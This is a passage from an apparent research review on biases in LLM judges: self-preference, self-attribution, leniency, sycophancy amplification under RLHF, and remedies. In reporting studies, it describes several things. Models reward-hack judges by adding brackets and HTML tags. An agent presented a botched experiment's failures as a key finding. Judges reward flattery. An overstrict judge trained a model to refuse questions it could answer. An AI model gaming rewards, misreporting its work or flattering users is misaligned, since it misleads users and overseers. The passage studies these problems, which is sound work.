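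| Scores rise, the model lists fewer faults, and supplying the list brings scores back down | The training makes the model worse at finding faults |
| Accurate feedback in a warm style raises scores just as much | Warmth matters more than inflated verdicts |
| Accurate and harsh feedback raise scores just as much | Fine-tuning itself changes the scores, whatever the feedback |

The results will probably be mixed. For example, training on inflated feedback might raise a model's scores by 2 points for users' own essays and 0.3 points for anonymous ones, which would make it mostly a problem for assistants and a small one for graders. An experiment could feasibly detect the smaller effect. If the difference between two models' scores for the same essay has a standard deviation of 1 point, 400 essays give a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 points, not counting variation between training runs.

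A finding of no effect would be convincing only if the researchers first showed that the models trained on inflated feedback do overpraise users in conversation. If they don't, the training didn't work, and their unchanged grades would not show whether praise spreads to grading.

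## Models as critics of their own work

Coding agents often review their own changes before a person sees them, and a writing assistant may revise a draft using its own comments. A model might write the herb-delivery plan itself, leave out the cost of the van, and then give the plan a 7 when it deserves a 3.

The four extra points have three possible causes. The model may grade everyone's plans leniently, as many judges do with other people's papers and programs. It may favour text that it or a related model produced, even when the prompt doesn't name the author, which is self-preference. Or it may rate the plan higher because the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier output, which is self-attribution bias.

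A different comparison isolates each cause. S is again the average score over a set of texts, and a "new conversation" contains only the text and the request for a score, with no author named:

leniency = S(other models' plans, new conversation) − score those plans deserve

self-preference = S(own plans, new conversation) − S(other models' equally good plans, new conversation)

self-attribution bias = S(own plans, shown as its earlier output) − S(own plans, new conversation)

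In a hypothetical example, plans that deserve a 3 get 5.0 when another model wrote them and 5.5 when the judge wrote them. They get 7.0 when the conversation shows them as the judge's own earlier replies. Leniency then accounts for 2.0 of the 4.0 extra points, self-preference for 0.5 and self-attribution bias for 1.5.

Self-attribution bias is the easiest of these to measure, because the text being graded stays the same. Self-preference is much harder to measure, because a model that writes better plans than other models ought to give its own plans higher scores. Researchers therefore have to find equally good work by other models for comparison.

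### One patch in three places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by placing the same work at different points in a conversation. In the code-quality test, a model wrote a patch (a code change) for a real software issue and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The issue's tests showed whether the patch worked.

The models rated patches in three settings:

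- **New conversation:** the user's message contained the patch and described it as "a proposed code patch".
- **Same reply:** the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.
- **Earlier turn:** the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user's next message asked for a rating.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.89 in the same reply and 0.92 after an earlier turn. So out of 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch, GPT-5 rated the failing patch higher about 1 time in a new conversation, 11 times in the same reply and 8 times after an earlier turn.

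GPT-5 separated the failing patches from the working ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, so an inability to spot the faults can't explain this drop. A score of 0.99 is very high for judging code without running it, so most of the failing patches were probably easy to recognise. The effect could be larger or smaller with subtler bugs.

Equal leniency towards every patch can't explain the drop either, because it wouldn't change how the patches rank. Ratings rose most for the patches that failed. Part of the reason may be that a working patch rated 9 can rise by only one point, but a developer relying on the ratings would still let more broken code through.

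The bias was also much stronger when the model had written the code itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as Claude's own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models must in some way recognise their own answers. Developers who test self-review on stored patches from another model could therefore greatly overestimate how reliable it will be in use.

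All ten models showed the bias in some settings, but it was weaker and less consistent on essays and questions where the models were rating text they hadn't produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated a patch's security risk rather than its correctness, giving it more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

The simplest remedy is to move the patch to a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes somewhat more compute because the model has to process the text again.

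### Why flattery of users is a poor explanation

Khullar and colleagues did not study flattery, so any conclusion about it from their results is an inference. Training a model to praise users should mainly inflate its ratings of text in the user's message, because that is where users put their essays and plans. In their experiment, the inflated ratings were for text in the assistant's turn, and the same patch was rated more accurately in the user's message. A habit of flattering users therefore doesn't straightforwardly explain the bias.

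The new conversation didn't present the patch as the user's own work, so the experiment can't show whether models rate their own code more generously than their users' code. A model with a large ownership effect might have rated the patch just as generously if the user had claimed to have written it. A version in which the user says "I wrote this patch" would allow that comparison.

A broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model inflates a patch's rating to please the user even though the patch isn't the user's work, might still play a part, but it is unlikely to explain most of the bias. Someone who asked for a patch would like to hear that it works, but would presumably be just as pleased to hear this about GPT-5's patch when it appears in Claude's turn, and Claude did not inflate those ratings much. Other pairs of models showed the same pattern, with the inflation concentrated where a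 model rated its own patches.

### Telling the model who wrote the work

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a piece of code had little effect on how it rated the code's security risk. They put the same code in a new conversation and said that the model had written it, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. Showing the code as the model's own earlier output changed the ratings much more.

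Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that models rate work higher when it is labeled as their own. To keep writing style from revealing who made the work, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Calling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score by 0.43 points. Who had actually made the selection hardly mattered. With the "your own" label, the models gave their own selections an average of 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91.

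The two results conflict less than they seem to. A rise of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. The differences that Khullar and colleagues regarded as small could therefore include a label effect of roughly this size. In a second test by Chae and colleagues, on research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 points. It also lowered scores for feasibility, so the judges didn't favor work labeled with their own name on every criterion.

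Eight of the ten judges gave lower scores to selections credited to "another language model" than to the same selections with no label. GPT-5.5 was one of them, and its scores for selections labelled as its own stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled "your own" but didn't change its scores for those credited to another model. Anyone who measures bias by comparing these two labels also needs an unlabelled version, because otherwise harsher grading of other models' work will look like lenient grading of the judge's own.

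### Self-preference after allowing for quality

Chae and colleagues also had the judges rate every selection without a label. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

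With those two judges included, the same calculation gave 0.18 points. In a version that let the bias differ from judge to judge, the average effect was not significant, but the differences between judges were large. The average can be near zero even when some judges favour their own work, if others grade their own too harshly.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people's ratings to allow for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three trained human annotators scored them too. Leaving out terms for related models and for the quality being rated, the calculation is:

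judge's score = a + b · human score + g · (1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0) + error

Each judge has its own a, b and g. For a given judge, a measures how generously it scores all models, b measures how closely it follows the human scores, and g measures its self-preference. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, the judge gives an answer with a human score of 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer itself and 0.40 if another model did.

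By this measure, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, Llama 3 8B scored its own too low, and two older Claude models showed almost no bias. Noise in the human scores may explain some of the difference. If a judge's answers are better than most and the human scores capture only part of that advantage, the calculation will count the rest as self-preference. This would mainly affect the strongest models, which in this study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

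A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. A judge that couldn't solve the problem may not recognise a correct solution, and would then be nearly as likely to choose another model's wrong answer as its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by repeating four earlier studies with an extra control.

They first had a judge choose between its own inferior answer and a better one from another model. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from a third model and had the judge choose again. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

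excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

The table shows some of their results, including two of the largest excesses:

| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Picks another model's inferior answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
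| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Most of that self-preference came from judges that couldn't tell which answer was better, regardless of who wrote the answers. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias, though some of these figures rest on few questions, such as the result for Qwen2.5 72B, which comes from 20.

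The control answers might have contained different and more obvious mistakes than the judge's own answers. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge. Having the judge reason before choosing reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

Most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested are now old models, but newer ones still favour their own answers on some tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other models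 gave it. If a model ranks its own answer 3rd and the others rank it 4.2 on average, the difference is 1.2 places.

The average difference was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. This figure slightly overstates the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes other answers down. If every judge moves its own answer up by x places, the other seven answers each fall by x/7 on average, so the measured difference is x + x/7. A difference of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a move of about 1.07 places.

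Random error can't account for this result. It pulls ranks towards the middle, so it would make a judge seem too generous to its own answers if they were weak and too harsh if they were strong. But the comparison doesn't show that the other judges were right. A model that treats a full list of cautions as part of a good medical answer will write such answers and rank them highly, which would count as self-preference even if that standard were correct. Expert rankings of the same answers would help settle whether models ranked their own answers more accurately than the other judges did.

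Naming the author of each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues' label increased it, possibly because "your own" clearly identifies the judge as the author, while a judge may not be able to identify its own model name. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was 0.53 to 0.62 places, about half as large as on the doctors' questions.

Comparisons with human preferences give different results for different models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. In nine of them, the judge chose the related model's responses 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points more often than expected from the choices of human annotators and unrelated judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7. The bias was largest for overall quality and naturalness, where judges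 have the most freedom, and smallest for safety. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found almost no bias in one version of DeepSeek-V3. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at picking the better response but tended to favour other models' work over its own.

These differences make it hard to treat self-preference as a general effect of training assistants to please people, since all of these models had some such training. They also mean that a developer can't assume a capable judge will grade its own work fairly, and has to measure the bias for each model and task.

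### Missing faults in their own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as designing charts and planning experiments. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Researchers could use tasks like these to test whether models prefer their own attempts to better work by people. A model that did so might be favouring itself, but it might also have missed the faults in its own work, or like the way models write and present things in general. A comparison in the style of Roytburg and colleagues could separate these causes by having each model choose between the human work and an equally flawed attempt by a different model. If it still chose the other model's attempt, favouring its own work wouldn't explain the choice.

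In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A model that makes this mistake will probably rate its own report too highly, even if it has no tendency to flatter or to favor its own work, because it doesn't know that the experiment went wrong.

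### Revising the same essay five times

The problem can grow when a model repeatedly revises its work to satisfy its own judgments. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using models that are now long out of date. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored an essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Each essay went through this cycle five times, and neither copy's weights changed.

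The judge's scores were close to those of human readers at first but rose well above them as the revisions went on, and by the last round the human scores had fallen. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Human readers found that the essays' ideas, detail and style stopped improving after one revision or got worse in the last few.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without access to the earlier discussion. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, even though GPT-3.5 had written the revisions. General leniency and self-preference should have raised these scores too, so most of the inflation probably came from something about the shared conversation.

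The judge could have been rewarding essays for following its own advice. If it had told the author to make the opening more vivid, a more vivid opening would look like progress even if it made the essay worse. This differs slightly from the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because the judge and the author had separate instructions and the judge wasn't told that a model had written the revisions.

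However, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was no longer statistically significant when the judge and author saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even when the judge saw more. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring guide in the same way. But each version of the test used only 23 essays, so they could have missed a real gap.

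GPT-4 did better. It also scored the essays in the middle rounds too high, but the human scores rose again towards the end. Current models may do better still, and a repeat of the experiment should test them on business plans as well as essays. It should keep a judge that sees only the latest version, because that was enough in the 2024 test to show that the scores no longer matched the quality of the writing.

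## Lenient judges as a source of training reward

When developers use a judge's scores as reward, the judge's errors can shape another model's behaviour. A judge may overrate weak work, for example by giving every business plan at least a 7, so that a hopeless plan earns as much reward as a mediocre one. A judge may also give higher scores to replies that flatter the user, which trains the other model to flatter. A judge can have either fault without the other, so fixing one may not fix the other.

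*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers anything that moves the score without making the reply better, such as length, sycophancy or a reply's claim to be correct. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of quality. A model can exploit a bonus for praise, but not a bias that adds the same amount to every reply.

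### Four comments on one plan

GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm of the kind that compares each reply with its group's average. It turns each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training reinforces replies with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one.

Suppose an assistant writes four comments on the herb-delivery plan that deserve scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table shows how five judges would grade them. The last column is for developers who instead use every reply with a score of at least 7 as an example for supervised fine-tuning.

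| Judge | Scores | Advantages | Replies kept at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 1 |
| Adds 2 to every score | 4, 6, 8, 10 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 2 |
| Raises every score below 7 to 7 | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | 4 |
| Accurate, but adds 3 for praise in the worst comment | 5, 4, 6, 8 | −0.51, −1.18, 0.17, 1.52 | 1 |
| Raises low scores to 7, then adds 3 for that praise | 10, 7, 7, 8 | 1.63, −0.82, −0.82, 0 | 4 |

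Adding 2 to every score has no effect on GRPO, but it lets a mediocre comment through the filter. The floor at 7 does more damage because it gives the three worst comments the same score. GRPO then no longer rewards a comment worth 6 more than one worth 2, and the filter keeps every comment.

The best comment still stands out under the floor, and its advantage even rises, because GRPO divides by a smaller spread. But once leniency has removed the real differences between comments, this division also gives chance differences full weight. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 would give exactly the same advantages as 7, 7, 7 and 8, even if the extra tenth of a point were noise.

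If all four comments deserve less than 7, the judge gives each of them a 7 and the model learns nothing from the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a system combines a judge's score with a check of whether the output works, only the check can rank a group of replies that all got the same score from the judge. A floor on the judge's scores therefore does the most harm early in training, when most of a model's attempts are weak.

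Pairwise choices behave in much the same way. Four comments make six pairs, and adding 2 to every score changes none of the verdicts. The floor doesn't change the verdicts on the three pairs that include the best comment, but it turns the other three into ties, so a judge that breaks ties at random gets 4.5 of the six right on average.

Suppose the worst comment calls the plan brilliant and never mentions the van, and the judge adds 3 points for the praise. If the judge is otherwise accurate, this comment overtakes only the one worth 4, and training still discourages it. With the floor, it comes first in the group and wins all three of its pairs. Leniency doesn't create the bias toward praise, but it lets a much smaller bias put the worst comment first. The lenient judge needs to add only slightly more than 1 point for praise, while the accurate judge would need to add more than 6.

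### When another option has a fixed reward

Uniform leniency can affect reinforcement learning too, if the model has an option whose reward the judge doesn't set. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5.

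With a perfect judge, answering pays when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the judge accepts 96% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, like the lenient judge of business plans described earlier. If p is the chance of being right, the break-even point is:

0.96p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.5

This gives p ≈ 0.18, so the model earns more by guessing even when it is probably wrong.

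Yue and Vance trained models with verdicts from Qwen3.5-9B as the reward. At its default setting, this judge accepted 70–80% of the models' answers before training, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer every question. After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key supplied the reward.

The wrong answers that a judge accepted in training mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The model had memorised each rewarded mistake for its own question. But a judge's preferences about the form of an answer did carry over. When a judge rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

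Yue and Vance didn't test praise, but a model can open almost any reply with a compliment, just as it can make almost any reply longer. A judge's bias toward praise should therefore spread more easily than its mistake about one particular plan.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge that favours agreement trains a model to do the same. They chose 20 values that appear in real conversations with AI, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but several rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favours responses that "validate" the user's views and penalises those that challenge them. The social harmony rubric favours responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. Each value also had a matching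 rubric that rewarded its opposite, such as honest, critical assessment instead of supportiveness.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, using GRPO for 1,000 steps. For each prompt the model wrote eight replies, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them from 1 to 5. A different grader, which didn't see the rubrics, then measured how often each trained model agreed with users' claims when it should have challenged them.

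After training, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% for the rubrics that stressed the values and 36.93% for their opposites. A judge with a neutral rubric produced 37.89%. The gap grew throughout training:

| Training step | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end, all 20 values had a gap in the same direction. Supportiveness had the largest, at 5.98 points.

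However, the researchers had selected the values to produce this effect. They had a model rate how likely each of 3,602 value labels was to encourage sycophancy. For 200 of them, they then asked which of two replies a judge who strongly prized the value would choose, and they took their 20 from the top 50. When they repeated the training with 20 random values, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. For instance, stressing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it.

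The experiment therefore shows that a judge's rubric can make the trained model sycophantic, but not how often this happens by accident. Some of the rubrics came close to telling the judge to reward agreement, so it is perhaps surprising that the average gap was only 3 points. But the gap was still growing when training stopped, and larger models might respond differently. The test also covers agreement in general, and only about a fifth of its messages concern the quality of something the user has made.

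### Why training can magnify a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when training increases agreement with false beliefs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference tuning with a reward model. Under ideal conditions the result is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β · reward)

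β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. Agreeing earns one point more than correcting. With β = 1, the weight on agreeing is 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, against 0.6 for correcting, so agreement rises to 64%. With β = 2, it rises to 83%. If correcting earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 20% with β = 1. The same training can therefore reduce sycophancy or worsen it, depending on which response earns more reward.

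The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time after training with β = 1, so models that are already confident of the right answer are somewhat protected.

Agreeing and correcting replies each earn a range of rewards, so Shapira and colleagues compare the average of e^(β · reward) for the two groups, where β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. When β is small, comparing average rewards gives the same answer. When β is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can raise that group's average above the other's, even if most agreeing replies score badly.

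The reward gap depends on the average log-odds that people choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one. This average can favour one kind of reply even when people choose the other more often, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. If people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

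The researchers took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. So although these reward models favour agreement on only a minority of prompts, those prompts could still cause problems.

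The mathematics applies to any reward, including an LLM judge's score. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or from models could avoid human raters' biases. That works only if the judge doesn't share those biases, and many judges were trained on human preferences. Extending the result from agreement to praise is reasonable but untested, since the experiments used factual questions.

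The proposed remedy is to constrain training so that the model does not agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. The smallest change to the reward that achieves this is a penalty for agreeing when the user is wrong. In the example with a one-point gap, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at 40%. The constraint prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove any that was already there.

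The researchers derived this penalty but didn't train a model with it. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A version for praise would be harder to build, because its detector would have to assess whether the user's work deserved the praise. If the detector scores weak plans too highly, it won't penalise praise for them.

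### When a model rewards itself

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several replies to each prompt and then scores them as a judge. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a preference pair, and the developer trains the model directly on such pairs. The updated model then writes and judges the replies for the next round. If the model favored praise when judging, that bias would therefore affect which examples it was trained on next.

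In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected replies become more alike from round to round. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the scores that GPT-4o-mini, the outside judge, gave them shrank ninefold. Training on pairs makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, so when the two are nearly the same, the changes largely cancel out. Part of the shrinkage could come from GPT-4o-mini's scores getting closer together as the replies improved. But the model's internal representations of the two replies also grew more similar, which the outside judge's leniency can't explain.

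To restore the contrast between chosen and rejected replies, Wang and colleagues took the rejected reply from the original model whenever that model's worst reply scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary, more advanced version of the model to supply better chosen replies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers to everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of comparisons when trained with this method, compared with 19.7% when trained with ordinary self-rewarding.

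This could help or hurt with flattery. If every reply flatters the user, the judge has no plain alternative to reject, so its preference for praise no longer affects training, although the flattery remains. Using plainer replies from the original model as the rejected ones could make training reward flattery again, since the flattering reply would win each pair. Wang and colleagues didn't measure flattery, so this is only a possibility.

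A model trained on pairs of replies can be used to rank a new pair in two ways. A developer can ask it to judge the replies, or check which reply training has made relatively more likely. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* that these two rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs in Mistral 7B, as would be expected by chance. The disagreement rate on new pairs was 49.5% in the first round and 52.5% in the third.

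Their solution trains the two rankings to agree and learns only from pairs on which they do. This improved the model's answers, but two rankings can agree and both be wrong. If both favour praise, the method will keep pairs in which the answer with more praise ranks higher. Africa and Mani found that training for consistency usually increased sycophancy in models that already had it, which makes this a realistic concern.

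Flattery could grow in self-rewarding training even if the judge's bias toward it stayed the same. Suppose 20% of replies flatter the user, the judge gives those replies an extra half point, and each round starts from the previous round's model. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The share of flattering replies rises to 29%, then 40%, then 53%. A separate judge with the same fixed bias would have the same effect.

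For a self-reinforcing loop to form, learning to flatter would also have to make the model give flattery higher marks when it judges, so that the half-point bonus grew. This is plausible, but none of the self-rewarding studies described here demonstrates it. The Meta-Rewarding experiment showed that a model's marks can become more generous during such training, but there the training rewarded generous marks directly. In the SIGMA experiment, where one model wrote its own tasks and judged its own answers, sycophancy under pushback fell slightly.

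Researchers could test for this loop by measuring, after each round, how often the model overpraises users' work and how many extra points it gives a flattering reply over a plain one with the same content. They would also need a second run in which the judge stays fixed. If flattery grew only when the judge could change, that would be good evidence of a loop.

### Making the scores distinguish good work from bad

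Requiring a judge to cite evidence can make its scores more accurate. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used rubrics as the training reward, and its judge sometimes gave high scores to replies that merely claimed to be correct. The researchers then told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it passed. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from unfair rejections, since a reply can meet a criterion without containing a single sentence that shows it. Even so, a judge that must quote a required detail, such as the cost of a van in a budget, can hardly overlook its absence.

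Sun and colleagues tested judges of computer-use agents and found that two thirds of the judges' errors were accepting unfinished tasks. They suggest that telling judges to explicitly check whether the task was completed might help more than combining several judges, but they haven't tested this.

Human-scored anchors are pieces of work that people have already scored. A developer could show the judge the herb-delivery plan with its score of 3, alongside plans that deserve a 6 and a 9, or add such plans to each batch to check whether the judge's standard is changing. If the judge scores everything 2 points too high, the developer can subtract 2. That correction would fix the filter and the choice between answering and saying "I don't know", but would make no difference to GRPO.

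Anchors can reveal a floor in the judge's scores, but converting the scores can't remove it. If plans worth 3 and 6 both get a 7, any conversion will give them the same score again. Showing the judge scored examples might make it use more of the scale, though in the clock-drawing test this helped GPT-5 much less with the worst drawings than with the best ones.

A separate, frozen judge keeps the grading standard fixed during training and avoids the bias of a model that favours its own work. But it may be just as lenient, and the model in training can still learn to exploit it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small separate judge scored answers to school mathematics problems by comparing them with the correct answers. Its scores rose sharply during training, while the model's real accuracy peaked early. The model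 had learned to get undeserved high scores by adding brackets and HTML tags.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the worst of this, as did a penalty on the size of the training gradients. The gradient penalty gave better final accuracy, and a weaker judge with it matched a stronger judge without it. Such penalties limit how far a model can exploit any flaw in the reward, including a bias toward praise, but they don't correct the judge.

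### Making the judge indifferent to praise

Hiding the author's identity from a judge works well when the judge scores the work itself. A judge of business plans doesn't need to know who wrote them. When a model judges its own output, the developer can put that output in a new conversation to avoid self-attribution bias. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts than on ratings from independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

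Preventing lenient grading is harder when the model in training comments on users' plans. The judge can check a comment's accuracy against an unattributed plan, but it still sees any praise in the comment. It also can't tell whether encouragement is appropriate without knowing, for example, whether the user is a child or an engineer. A developer could use one judge to check accuracy without information about the author and another to score tone with the full conversation. Capping the reward for tone would stop warmth from making up for an omission such as a missing van.

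Rubrics that reward finding faults are easy to try. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, rubrics that asked for things like "blunt honesty" and correction of the user's errors reduced inappropriate agreement by about 1 point on average compared with the neutral rubric, a small effect for such pointed instructions.

Developers can also retrain the judge. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for 12 biases, including sycophancy. For the sycophancy test, a model rewrote pairs of replies that people had already compared, removing agreement and flattery from the preferred reply and adding them to the other. A second model checked that the preferred reply was still better, and 295 pairs passed. The table shows how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

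| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 10.5% |
| o4-mini | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% |
| Auto-J-13B (trained specifically to judge) | 50.3% |

These models are no longer current, and not every changed verdict was due to bias. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so much of its apparent bias may be inconsistency. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

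To reduce the biases, the researchers trained judges on examples in which a worse reply had an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as flattery or a confident tone. The results below combine all 12 biases for the judge that writes out its verdicts, and the nine that apply to reward models for the other:

| Judge | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
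|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B judge, ordinary training | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge, bias training | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary training | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, bias training | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The drawbacks were modest. Accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.0 and 2.6 points for the two judges. Results on four general tests of judging were mixed, and both judges dropped about 4 points on one of them.

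This remedy addresses the preference for flattering replies and wasn't designed to reduce leniency. Because the benchmark compares pairs of replies, a judge could do well on it while giving every reply at least a 7.

### When the cure makes the judge too harsh

The two retrained judges may have overcorrected by learning to treat features such as flattery as signs of a bad reply. That works when the test adds flattery to the worse reply, but in ordinary use a good comment on a good plan also contains praise. A judge that ignored irrelevant features should be about equally accurate on the original and altered pairs, but these two were 5.3 and 6.5 points more accurate on the altered ones. These figures don't prove overcorrection, because the check on the altered pairs may have kept the easier ones.

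The experiment with fault-finding rubrics couldn't have detected this problem. Its test messages contained invalid, disputed and unverifiable claims, but none that the researchers had marked as valid, so a model that had learned to object to everything would have looked like a success.

Yue and Vance show that a strict judge can also do a lot of damage. Their lenient judges had taught models to guess, so they tightened the judges until each accepted only 35% of a model's original answers. The training set included 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. Llama was then tested on questions about former states' capitals that were not in the training set. It said "I don't know" to 98% of the ones it had answered correctly before training, but still named the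 capitals of present-day countries.

The model could still give the correct answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. They also confirmed that the 12 verdicts caused the refusals. In a copy of a less strict judge's verdicts, they changed only those 12 by hand from accepted to rejected, and refusals on new questions rose from 5% to 90%.

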